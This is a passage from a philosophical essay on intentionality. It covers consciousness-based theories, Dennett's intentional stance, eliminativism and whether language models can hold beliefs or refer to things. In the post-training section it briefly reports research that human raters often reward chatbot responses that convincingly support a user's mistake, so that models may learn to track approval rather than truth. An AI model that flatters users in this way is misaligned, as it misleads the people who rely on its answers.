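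Strawson also thinks that what a thought is about depends partly on its causes. He describes Lucy, who is thinking of a moose called Mandy that she has seen, and Louis, who has exactly the same experience because of a freak event in his brain. Only Lucy's thought is about Mandy. On this version of the theory, a thought's causes determine which things it could be about, and experience determines which of those it is about. This is more plausible than the view that experience alone settles the matter, and it leaves causal theories with a substantial role.

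### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

An unconscious belief that Vienna is in Austria still seems to be about Vienna. Searle tried to accommodate such beliefs with his connection principle, which says that an unconscious state is intentional only if it could become conscious. He reasoned that every intentional state presents its object under some aspect, and that only consciousness, not any fact about neurons or behaviour, can settle which aspect it is. An unconscious state must therefore owe its aspect to the conscious thoughts it can produce. The belief about Vienna can become conscious, but many of the unconscious processes cognitive scientists describe, such as those that work out the grammar of a sentence, cannot, so the principle implies that they are not intentional.

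Pitt, who agrees with Searle that thought depends on experience, shows that the compromise fails. Searle says that an unconscious belief is only a brain state that can cause a conscious thought. But being able to cause a thought that has an aspect isn't the same as having an aspect. If the unconscious belief does have its own aspect, then having one doesn't require consciousness, and Searle loses the reason for his principle.

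Strawson accepts the consequence that Searle wanted to avoid, that a belief isn't about anything while its holder isn't thinking about it. He thinks the belief is then only a disposition, for example to say yes when asked whether grass is green, and that dispositions aren't about anything. He compares such a disposition to an object's power to give people experiences of red, which isn't itself red.

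Other defenders say that unconscious states have aboutness in a secondary sense. For Kriegel, such a state is about whatever an ideal interpreter, who is perfectly rational and knows all the other facts, would take it to be about. The original aboutness is then in the interpreter's conscious thoughts. Pitt objects that being interpretable as thinking something isn't thinking it, just as being interpretable as in pain isn't being in pain. He compares unconscious states to the photographs on a computer's hard drive, which contains no pictures, only code from which a program can produce them.

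Denying that unconscious beliefs are about anything is a problem because we use them to explain what people do. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke raised a problem of this kind for Searle's approach. A man whose conscious thoughts about women are all fair-minded might still keep passing over women for promotion. We would naturally say that he has sexist beliefs he isn't aware of. Pitt can say that brain states without content cause the man's behaviour. But to explain why the behaviour affects women and not men, we have to mention those states' connections with women, and Shea would say that such connections can give them content.

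The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute over whether aboutness requires consciousness may be partly about words. Both sides agree that unconscious states have functions and track things, and that treating them *as if* they were about those things is useful. If so, much of psychology relies on this secondary sense of aboutness and could do without the original kind.

### Guessing at what one cannot see

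Blindsight seems to separate aboutness from consciousness more sharply, because the patient's visual state may never be conscious. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz studied people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The damage leaves blind areas in which they report seeing nothing. He presented things inside a blind area and asked the patients to guess about them. As Pitt describes the results, patients who had to guess whether a light had flashed were right far more often than chance, and in some cases patients' guesses were perfect. Some could also guess how an irregular figure continued when half of it lay in the blind area.

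The evidence that the patients experienced nothing there is mainly their own reports. If those reports are right, an unconscious state carried information about the light and guided their answers. When a guess was wrong, it is natural to say that this state misrepresented what was there.

The simplest reply is that the state carries information about the light but isn't a thought about it. This fits the results, since correct guesses don't show that the state has one definite content. It might equally concern the light or the signals from the retina. But a theory based on functions could determine which, as Neander's does for the frog, so this reply depends on the earlier arguments that functions aren't enough.

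Pitt also considers whether the patients have visual experiences they aren't conscious of. He cites evidence that some people with blindsight can tell colours apart in the blind area. People with complete achromatopsia are conscious of what they see, but they see only black, white and grey and can't tell things apart by colour. People normally tell colours apart by experiencing them, so perhaps people with blindsight still have that experience unconsciously. Pitt admits that the argument is inconclusive, because the information might reach them without any experience. The suggestion would also make the theory very hard to test, because whenever an unconscious state seemed to be about something, a defender could say that it was an experience nobody had noticed.

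### One witch or two?

The theory seems to handle thoughts about things that don't exist well. Kriegel points out that three plausible claims can't all be true: we can represent things that don't exist, nobody can stand in a relation to what doesn't exist, and representing a thing is standing in a relation to it. He rejects the third. He thinks that thinking of Bigfoot is having a certain kind of experience, much as limping is walking in a certain way, not being related to a thing called a limp.

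In *A New Puzzle for Phenomenal Intentionality*, Clutton and Sandgren raise a difficulty for this approach. Jack and Jill read the same newspaper report that a witch is terrorising their village. Jack judges that the witch has been blighting the mares, and Jill judges that she has been killing the sows. They seem to be thinking about the same witch, although there is no witch. The difficulty is to explain what makes their thoughts about the same thing if each of them is just having an experience of a certain kind.

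Having exactly the same experiences can't be what makes Jack and Jill think about the same witch, because then they could never disagree about her. Jack may think she is evil while Jill thinks she is well-meaning but misguided. Requiring only similar experiences raises another problem. Suppose Jack and Jill both come to think that one witch blighted the mares. Jack thinks she also killed the sows, but Jill thinks a different witch did. From Jack's point of view, his thought about the mares' witch is about the same thing as Jill's thought about the sows' witch, but from Jill's point of view it isn't. Two experiences are either similar in the required way or not, so similarity doesn't explain why both answers seem right.

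A defender could say that which similarities matter depends on the context, though nobody has worked out how. The defender could also say that both thoughts are about one abstract or merely possible witch, but Kriegel's approach was meant to do without such objects. Or the defender could deny that sharing a topic is a matter of intentionality at all. Clutton and Sandgren find this odd, because when no object exists, nearly all we have to go on is how people represent it, which the theory was supposed to explain.

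The obvious explanation is that both thoughts come from one newspaper report. Clutton and Sandgren doubt that a shared source is always necessary, but it seems to be what matters here. Strawson could accept this, since he already gives causes a role in Lucy's thought about Mandy, so the puzzle doesn't refute the theory. But it suggests that experience alone can't explain how two people think about the same thing.

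### What follows for brains and machines

The view that aboutness requires consciousness doesn't require anything non-physical. Strawson assumes physicalism and counts experience as physical, and Searle thought that brains cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this view and a causal theory of content could even both be true, if consciousness itself turned out to consist in keeping track of things.

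The main argument for the theory is harder to reconcile with physicalism. If all the physical facts leave open whether someone is thinking of rabbits or of rabbit parts, and experience settles the matter, then experience isn't one of the physical facts. Adam Pautz, who defends a version of the theory, objects to the argument partly for this reason. A physicalist can claim only that causes and functions don't settle what the person is thinking of when we leave out whatever physical facts make up experience.

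On this theory, a machine has original intentionality only if it is conscious, so we can't know whether its states are about anything in that sense until we know whether it has experiences. Pitt describes a computer that receives codes for "if p then q" and "p" and produces the code for "q". He says the computer isn't reasoning, because reasoning is a kind of experience and he assumes the computer has none. That assumption leaves open whether some other machine could be conscious. We couldn't tell whether a machine is conscious from its behavior either, since Strawson's robot collects its pyramids perfectly well without any experience.

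Even consciousness might not be enough for aboutness. Strawson describes a man in a daze who sees a scene only as an array of colours and doesn't take it to be a scene of anything. Strawson says the man's experience has no intentionality until he comes to. A machine that had only experiences like the dazed man's would not be thinking about anything.

A machine with no experience could have states that track things, have functions and go wrong. Strawson and Pitt would deny that these states have original intentionality, but they also deny it of a person's belief that Vienna is in Austria while that person is thinking about lunch. Anyone who thinks the belief really is about Vienna at that moment has less reason to insist that a machine must be conscious for its states to be about anything.

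## Is representation only a way of describing a system?

A woman who believes that Vienna is in Austria will look for trains to Austria when she wants to go there, and will correct a friend who puts the city in Germany. Philosophers who explain aboutness by consciousness and those who explain it by function disagree about why her thoughts are about Vienna, but both assume that some deep fact explains it. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, holds that successful prediction is enough, so that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as rational is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

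### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. We would have to do this to predict how an alarm clock would behave if someone pumped it full of liquid helium. From the design stance, we assume that the clock will do what its maker designed it to do, so we expect it to ring at the time it is set for without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to pursue its goals. For example, a chess player usually has many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen are reasonable, and we can expect the player to choose one of those.

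We could also say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and then predict that it won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs to it doesn't help us predict anything.

Robert Nozick worried that Dennett's account makes belief depend on how clever the observer is. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from the movements of particles, without needing to think of anyone as having beliefs. Dennett answers that these Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they could predict every movement of his fingers. But they might not notice that countless other movements, by him or by another broker, would have had the same effect on the market, because all of them are ways of ordering the shares. We can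 choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds in predicting behavior is an objective fact.

Dennett also partly answers the example of the two farms, where the same program might be counting sheep or litres of milk. A simple thermostat could just as easily control the water level in a tank, so there is little reason to say that its states are about temperature. Suppose we give it a camera that recognises shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the same machine could do. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, though Dennett says others always remain possible in principle.

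Dennett's view has more trouble with systems that behave alike but work differently. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up its next line. We could predict its replies very well by treating it as rational, but it is hard to believe that it thinks about what it is saying. Dennett could reply that nobody could build such a machine, because it would have to store an astronomical number of conversations. He could add that any real system this versatile needs a sophisticated inner organisation. That is probably true. But if the inner organisation matters, then being predictable in this way is good evidence that a system has beliefs, not what makes it have them.

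### A drinks machine in Panama

Dennett's best-known example is an American drinks machine that enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. A metal slug sometimes puts it into Q too, which we call a mistake only because the machine's builders and owners wanted it to detect quarters. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) supposes that someone ships the machine to Panama. Machines of this kind can't tell US quarters from the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both from the same stock.

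If the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chose the vending machine to accept quarter-balboas, then the machine is right to accept them, and a US quarter now counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine arrived in Panama by accident, Dennett thinks its response to the first coin means nothing, though its later responses may mean something once somebody starts using it to accept quarter-balboas.

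Few philosophers would object to this account of a drinks machine, but Dennett thinks the same is true of people. Suppose someone takes a man called Jones to a planet of "schmorses", which look just like horses but are a different kind of animal. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly believe that it is a horse, or rightly believe that it is a schmorse? Fodor, Searle, Dretske and Burge think there is a fact about what Jones believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks we can only ask which interpretation works best, as we do with the machine.

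Dennett argues for this with a story about a man who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect his capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and form alliances with other robots, and over the centuries it may take up projects the man would never have wanted. Anyone who thinks artefacts can have only derived intentionality must accept that the robot's intentionality is derived too. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes living things as survival machines for their genes. So if the robot's intentionality is derived, Dennett argues, ours is as well.

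The word "derived" changes its meaning in this argument. The robot's states are supposed to get their content from an engineer's thoughts, but natural selection has no thoughts, and Dennett himself says that it involves no representation at all. If selection gives a frog's state content without anyone interpreting it, then that state has original intentionality in the usual sense. The comparison is therefore a better reason to credit the robot with original intentionality than to deny it to people. Dretske partly agreed. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, but couldn't have it when first made. Dennett replied that if learning can produce original intentionality in one animal, selection should be able to produce it in a species.

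Dennett is more convincing when he says that functions and surroundings don't always determine exactly what a thought is about. He imagines a tribe who call the explosive gas in their marshes "glug". All the glug they have encountered is methane, but they know no chemistry. If they also call acetylene "glug", nothing about them or their history determines whether they are wrong, and Dennett thinks there is no fact about whether they are. He seems right about that. But it is still a fact that they are talking about a gas and not frogs, so the example doesn't show that content is only a matter of interpretation.

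### Searle's thirsty lawn

Searle replies that Dennett mistakes "as if" intentionality for the real thing. We may say that a dry lawn is thirsty without supposing that it wants anything. In a footnote to his 1982 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, Searle complains that on Dennett's view nothing literally has intrinsic mental states, and that calling someone a believer is only taking a stance towards them. Dennett's own examples invite this complaint. He says that the intentional stance works a little even for lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

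Dennett can answer that the intentional stance helps us predict a great deal about people but very little about lightning. Searle can still object that taking a stance towards someone involves having thoughts about them. If those thoughts also need an interpreter, that interpreter's thoughts would need another, and so on without end.

Dennett stops the regress by saying that the patterns in intelligent behaviour exist "whether or not we care to see them". This makes him a kind of realist about belief, but he didn't always talk like one. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his later sketch of what he saw as an emerging consensus, on which there are "strictly speaking" no beliefs or desires, although we can't do without talking about them.

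A more consistent position keeps the test but drops the suggestion that interpreting a system as an agent makes it one. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects many people to find Dennett's account too dependent on the interpreter. He proposes asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an agent with beliefs and goals. Scientists accept many things they can't observe for similar reasons, without thinking that their explanations create them.

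### Does anyone think about anything?

Eliminativists draw a harsher conclusion than Dennett. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that belief and desire belong to a theory that people use to explain one another, and that the theory is probably false. He complained that it can't explain sleep, mental illness or learning, and that it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. Scientists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric and later found that it didn't exist. Churchland expected neuroscience to replace beliefs in the same way. His complaints are weak evidence against the theory, since a theory can leave sleep unexplained and still be right about why someone is running for a train.

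Churchland accepted that brains represent things, and came to think that they do so through patterns of activity across many neurons, which are more like maps than sentences. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg denies much more. In *The Atheist's Guide to Reality*, he claims that no thought is about anything, because thoughts are physical and no physical thing can be about another.

Secular Frontier's *I Seem to be Thinking about Alex Rosenberg* sets out Rosenberg's argument. A red octagon means "stop" only because drivers interpret it that way. A memory of Paris would also need an interpreter, but in the brain that could only be more neurons, which would need an interpreter in turn. Rosenberg concludes that knowing Paris is the capital of France is just having neurons wired into a circuit that turns certain inputs into certain outputs. A rat that learns where to find a life raft in a tank of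 water has also had its circuits rewired, and he sees no reason to say that it thinks about the raft.

The regress shows that not all content can come from interpretation. It doesn't rule out content that comes from learning or natural selection, so Rosenberg needs a separate argument against content from those sources. He has argued elsewhere that selection never gives a state one definite content. But the examples of the frog and the tribe who talk about glug suggest only that some states have imprecise content, not that they have none.

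Critics commonly object that eliminativism refutes itself. They say that to assert something is to express a belief, so anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs must have one. Churchland answered with a parody in which a vitalist argues that anyone who denies that living things contain a vital spirit must be dead, and that what dead people say means nothing. The vitalist assumes the theory in dispute. The critic likewise assumes that assertion requires belief, when a better theory might explain assertion differently.

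The parody works for Churchland, because he can say that his brain represents the world accurately even though it contains no beliefs. Rosenberg can't say this, because he holds that no thought is about anything. If he is right, the sentences in his book aren't about anything either, since written words get their aboutness from people who think. He anticipated the objection and asked readers to treat the book as rearranging their neural circuits, replacing inaccurate information with accurate information, much as one corrects a map. But a map is accurate only if it represents some place as it is. If the readers' circuits can be accurate in that sense, they are about something.

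Rosenberg's claim that aboutness is an illusion runs into the same problem, since having an illusion means misrepresenting something. None of this proves that eliminativism is false, because it may be that nothing is about anything and nobody can say so. But then nobody could believe eliminativism for a reason, and Rosenberg couldn't offer his book as an argument for it.

### Firing pins, frogs and edges

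A more limited doubt concerns the inner representations that scientists attribute to brains. In *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey (2007) asks what an inner state does that justifies calling it a representation. A gun's firing pin has the job of responding reliably when someone pulls the trigger, but nobody would say that it represents the trigger. Ramsey thinks that many so-called representations in neuroscience are only causal relays of this kind. A map is different, because someone can use the relations among its parts to find a way through a city, and will get lost if those relations are wrong.

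Simple theories based on function face a serious challenge, because something can fail to perform its function without misrepresenting anything. If someone drops a gun and it goes off, the firing pin has malfunctioned, but it hasn't represented the floor as a finger. The cells that make a toad turn towards a strip of cardboard may also be just relays, since they respond to a certain moving shape and help to produce a certain movement. The cells in the false-memory experiment on mice have a better claim to represent something because, unlike anything a firing pin does, their activity stood in for a box that wasn't there.

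In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that tracking something, as tree rings track a tree's age, is never enough to represent it as being a certain way. They accept that natural selection can direct a frog's behaviour at flies, but deny that this gives the frog a state with content, because selection doesn't determine whether the frog takes its target to be a fly, food or a small dark thing. On their view, content comes only with language and other shared practices in which people hold one another to standards of correctness.

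That fits the frog quite well, but it is less plausible for animals that plan routes or remember places. If tracking and natural selection can't produce content, Hutto and Myin also have to explain how creatures without any content could begin correcting one another's claims. And they set a high standard for content. A state might be wrong under some conditions even if it doesn't distinguish every way of describing the same fly.

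Frances Egan's view is easier to combine with ordinary neuroscience. She holds that a theory of a mental process specifies a mathematical function that some mechanism computes, and that talk of what its states represent in the world is a gloss on the theory. Her main example is David Marr's account of how vision begins, in which cells in the visual system compute:

∇²G ∗ I

Here I is the pattern of brightness in the image, G is a bell-shaped function that blurs it slightly, ∗ is the operation that applies the blur across the image, and ∇² measures how the slope of the brightness changes from place to place. The result crosses zero where brightness changes most steeply, which is often at the edge of an object, so scientists say that the mechanism detects edges. But Egan points out that the same mechanism would compute the same function in an ear, where it would have nothing to do with edges.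 We describe it in terms of edges because we wanted to know how animals see.

Egan can explain why it is hard to say whether a frog represents flies or food, because on her view scientists may choose the description that suits their question. She accepts that steep changes in brightness tend to occur at edges, and that this is part of why an animal with a mechanism that detects such changes can avoid walking into a wall. But she denies that these facts amount to a special relation of representing. Shea would say that facts of this kind give the mechanism's states their content, so the two disagree less than it first appears. Egan also needs to defend her mathematical contents against Kripke's sceptic, who would ask why the mechanism computes one function rather than another that differs only for images no eye will ever receive.

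### Beliefs in language models

Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who studies AI, treats the question about machines as one about how to use words. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says he did not mean to make the metaphysical claim, which some readers attributed to him, that a language model can't have beliefs because it just predicts the next word. He asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief" without qualification, and he thinks it becomes more appropriate by degrees.

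A language model in the strict sense only takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. Shanahan accepts that it encodes knowledge, but finds it misleading to attribute beliefs to something that doesn't act. A chatbot built around the model does act, and it is natural to say that it "thinks" a user wrote some paper. But if someone asks whether a nearby pot is full of water, the chatbot can't go and look. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations where someone can look, find something out and change what they say. Systems that take in images, run code or control a robot come progressively closer to doing this.

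This is good advice about how to use the word, and it agrees with Dennett's remarks about adding senses and abilities to a thermostat. But whether a system changes its answer after checking is a fact about the system, not about vocabulary. A coding agent that reports that a program works, runs it, gets an error and withdraws its report already does a little of what Shanahan asks for. We can still ask whether its inner states were about the program, even if Shanahan would rather not put the question that way.

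Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two popular arguments that language models have no mental states. The first relies on the models' strange failures. A few odd mistakes don't prove that an ability is missing, though a widespread pattern of them might. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", for example, but Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model receives the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so its problem is more with perceiving the letters than with counting them. Models also gave the stock answer to an altered version of a well-known riddle about a surgeon, though that answer no longer fitted. People make a similar mistake when they say how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, without noticing that it was Noah's ark.

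According to the second argument, we have no reason to suppose that a model reasons if we can explain what it does by how it works or how people trained it, for example by saying that it only multiplies matrices or predicts the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such explanations needn't rule out reasoning. Neurons explain what people do, and we don't usually conclude that people have no reasons. Someone who has to predict what follows "2 + 2 =" has an arithmetic problem to solve. We can also predict which problems a model will get right if we know that it can add, but not if we know only that it predicts tokens. They accept that the argument is stronger against a model's reports of conscious experience, because its training data contained so many such reports from humans.

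They conclude that we may cautiously attribute beliefs and desires to language models, but should be much more careful about consciousness. Their example of an undemanding account of belief is Fodor's, on which believing something means having an inner state with that content and the right effects on reasoning and behaviour. Their conclusion is much more modest than Cappelen and Dever's case for AI minds.

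That account has weak requirements for consciousness but stricter ones for content. Grzankowski and colleagues show that two common arguments against beliefs in language models fail, but this doesn't establish that any state inside a model has content. Dennett's account avoids this gap because it requires only successful prediction, but it also makes it too easy to count as a believer. On Fodor's account, we would have to find out what connects a model's states with the things its words seem to be about, and whether the model uses those states in a way that could have no equivalent in a firing pin's movements.

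## Can a system trained on text refer to things in the world?

A language model can answer questions about Vienna even if its developers trained it on nothing but text. Software first splits the text into tokens and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. The model transforms these vectors in many stages, and at each stage the vectors of earlier tokens affect those of later ones. "Play" therefore ends up with one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play", an example from Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*. From the last vector the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage of n tokens:

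P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During pre-training, an automatic procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in human text. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that control how it transforms vectors, to make that token more likely. If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.2 after "the cat sat on the", its error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and raising the probability to 0.25 reduces the error to about 1.39. After many such adjustments, words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. In post-training, developers then train the model further using examples of good responses to instructions and people's judgments about which of two responses is better.

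Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain, and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain." In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) ask whether this sentence has its ordinary meaning. They separate this from the harder question of whether the chatbot itself means that Madrid is the capital. We can also ask whether any of the inner states that produced the sentence are about Madrid. These three questions may have different answers. A photocopier can produce a meaningful page without having any states about the page's subject, and cells in an animal's visual system may represent an edge without the animal meaning anything by it.

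### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad's symbol grounding problem is the problem of how symbols can have meaning of their own if the machine that handles them responds only to their shapes. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) compares it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner can keep looking up words, but each definition contains only more Chinese words, so they never get to the things the words stand for. Harnad was writing about programs with hand-written symbols and rules, and he hoped neural networks could help connect the symbols with what a machine senses.

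In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case against language models. In their story, two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages in English through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail at questions such as how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never come across the things the words stood for. Language models now often answer such questions sensibly, so *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells the story so that the castaways may never notice that the octopus is answering. Even then, the octopus's signals seem to mean nothing except to the people who read them.

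In the octopus story, the castaways sent their messages because of what they had seen and eaten, so the patterns in the signals carry some information about coconuts. But tree rings carry information too, so carrying information isn't enough to show that the octopus's states are about coconuts.

One suggestion is that a language model learns about the world as a person born blind learns about colour, from what other people report. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, replies that blind people can understand these reports because they have connected enough other words with things they can touch, hear and do. He says about 1,000 such words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But a person has to learn those 1,000 directly, by being able to recognise and handle what they stand for, since otherwise every definition would lead only to more words.

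Harnad is right that definitions can't go on forever, but it doesn't follow that each speaker must connect their own words to the world. Perhaps a model's words can be connected to it through people who have handled apples. Harnad would answer that the words then mean something only to those people, not to the model. He admits that he doesn't know what "intrinsic meaning" is, and asks instead what would make words mean something *to* a machine. His question is closer to whether the chatbot itself means anything than to whether some of its states are about apples.

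### Can training give a model's states a function?

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the problem for language models the vector grounding problem, because these models calculate with vectors rather than the symbols that older systems used. They distinguish five things that people call grounding. Four of them link a word to another representation, which may be a sensory image, other words, what two speakers have agreed on, or a store of facts. Only the fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation with a thing in the world, so they take it to be the one that matters. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the one that matters but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

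The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for a state to refer. The state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. These conditions come from teleosemantics, and kinds of selection other than evolution could also meet them.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it after hearing or reading about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model is a further link in the same chain of testimony. The model depends on people for this link, but that doesn't mean its states are about uranium only because somebody interprets them that way. A pupil also depends on a teacher to learn about uranium, and nobody has to interpret the pupil's thoughts for them to be about it. Still, the pupil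 can learn some things without testimony, which a model can't do from text alone.

The second condition is harder to meet, because in pre-training a model succeeds by predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns post-training. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of responses and always prefer the more accurate one, and training makes responses like it more likely. If one response gives Madrid as Spain's capital and the other gives Barcelona, training favours the inner states that lead to the first. Those states remain in the model because they carry information about Spain, so carrying that information becomes their function. A model with such states can still give false answers, just as an organ can fail to perform its function.

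Real judges can reward only what they believe or like. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that people who rate chatbots often prefer a response that convincingly supports a user's mistake. So the function of some states may be to track what the judges will approve of rather than what is true. This resembles the dispute over whether a frog's state represents food or a small dark thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a reasonable answer for facts such as the capital of Spain. The judges believe that it is Madrid because it is Madrid, so the city helps explain why training favoured the state. This explanation fails when the judges are wrong or reward flattery. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that their argument works only for subjects on which training rewarded accuracy.

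Jumbly Grindrod has objected that it would be odd if post-training, a fairly marginal procedure, determined whether a model's states are about anything, since models are already impressive after pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is different from being about something, and that quite simple animals have states with content. This is a good reply, but Schüle holds that post-training mainly controls what a model outputs and doesn't much change its internal representations. If a state was already in the model and post-training merely kept it there, it seems more natural to look for the source of its content in pre-training.

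Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more cautiously, that pre-training should favour internal states that track situations in the world when those states make prediction more efficient. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A model could try to memorise each sentence about Madrid separately, but a single state that tracks which city is Spain's capital would help it predict all of them. The best evidence comes from a model that learned to predict moves in a board game and developed states that track the board.

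This argument works best where what people write can't easily differ from what is true. A record of legal moves determines where the pieces are, so a model can't predict moves well for long without tracking their positions. By contrast, if many people wrote that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model would reduce its error by predicting that sentence, even though it is false. Training would then favour tracking what people write about the wall over tracking what is true of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim about pre-training to certain domains, which seems wise.

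A machine version of the Swampman case also arises for their theory. Suppose a computer fills an untrained model with random numbers that happen to match those of a trained model exactly. The two models will answer every question the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that only the trained model's states refer to anything, though even brief further training would start to give the other model's states functions. Anyone who thought Swampman knew the way home will find this result hard to accept too. An ordinary copy of a trained model is a different case, because its numbers match the original's as a result of the training.

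A commenter on a 2026 post by Coelho Mollo and Millière raises a simpler objection. Engineers adjust the controllers that keep machines at a steady speed or temperature, and they keep the settings that work. If this kind of selection is enough for reference, many ordinary devices refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this for some controllers, since they don't think states need a mind or understanding to have content. The objection also suggests that content which depends on human judgments of success must belong to the humans. But people can select a system without interpreting its states. Breeders choose which dogs have puppies, but a sheepdog's perceptions of sheep would be about sheep even if no breeder interpreted them.

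### Are cameras and bodies enough?

On this account, a model trained only on text can refer to things, and a model trained on images may fail to. CLIP, for example, learned to match photographs with their captions, and its vectors for pictures of dogs are close to its vectors for the word "dog". But CLIP succeeded in training whenever it made the right match, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that training gave its states the function of representing dogs. This doubt is less convincing than the rest of their case. If efficient prediction of text can favour states that track the world, then efficient matching of captions with photographs, which were produced by light from actual dogs, might too.

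SayCan is a better example of a body that makes no difference. In this robot, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps, and a separate system carries them out. Nobody trains the language model further on whether the robot succeeds. If the robot drops a cup, the language model doesn't change, so connecting it to an arm has given its states no new functions. Similarly, what the legs of Searle's robot did didn't change the rules that the man inside it followed.

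Harnad could accept what Coelho Mollo and Millière say about SayCan. They object to his proposal because connecting a word with a sensory image still leaves the image needing a connection with the world. But Harnad wants the machine to recognise and handle actual apples, which involves more than relating one representation to another. The remaining disagreement is over whether a system without this ability can borrow all of its references from people who have it.

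### What does it take to refer to Paris?

It is also unclear what a model would have to borrow. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) argues that philosophers too often picture reference as a line from a single word to a single thing. We can't see such a line in another person, so we judge whether someone is referring to Paris by whether they can answer questions about it, distinguish it from Paris, Texas, accept corrections, and recognise when the conversation returns to it. Rhee calls the whole set of descriptions, memories, inferences, uses and corrections a referential profile.

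People build these profiles partly through perception and memory. A language model has only text shaped by people's dealings with Paris, which training turns into relations among the model's numbers. A few words of context can then select the part of the profile that fits the city in France or the one in Texas. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference that depends on language, but denies that they refer as people do.

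Profiles could help explain how one thing can be thought of in two ways, since a model, like the Greeks, could have different profiles for "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus". But a profile doesn't determine what a word refers to, since Putnam's two Oscars could have matching profiles for "water". Rhee accepts that reference also depends on a chain of earlier uses, and the difference in what the Oscars refer to must come from that chain.

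### The bat in the window

Even if a model's inner states refer to nothing, its sentences might have meanings, as the sentences a photocopier prints do. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's sentences have no meaning, because words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and language models lack them.

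In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, a woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," because she has mistaken an object there for the flying animal. Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally think she is talking about the equipment. If she were, her sentence would be true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge it false because she meant the animal. On that judgment, her intention determines what "bat" means in her sentence, even though another interpretation is more natural. If a model produced the same sentence with no intention at all, nothing would make it about either kind of bat.

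Many other words raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. A five-year-old boy who is 130 centimetres tall is tall for his age but short for a human being. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the problem extends even to words with one settled meaning, because any sound could have meant something else under other conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain. They think the speaker's intention settles which conventions apply.

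These examples show that intentions often determine which of the meanings available in a language applies, but not that there is no meaning at all without an intention. A railway station's computer may announce that the train to Vienna is late, although nobody intended to announce this on that day. If the train is on time, the announcement seems to be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that engineers decided in advance what each announcement would mean. That is fair, but the engineers' intention is much more remote than Sita's, and a chatbot's developers also intend it to produce English sentences.

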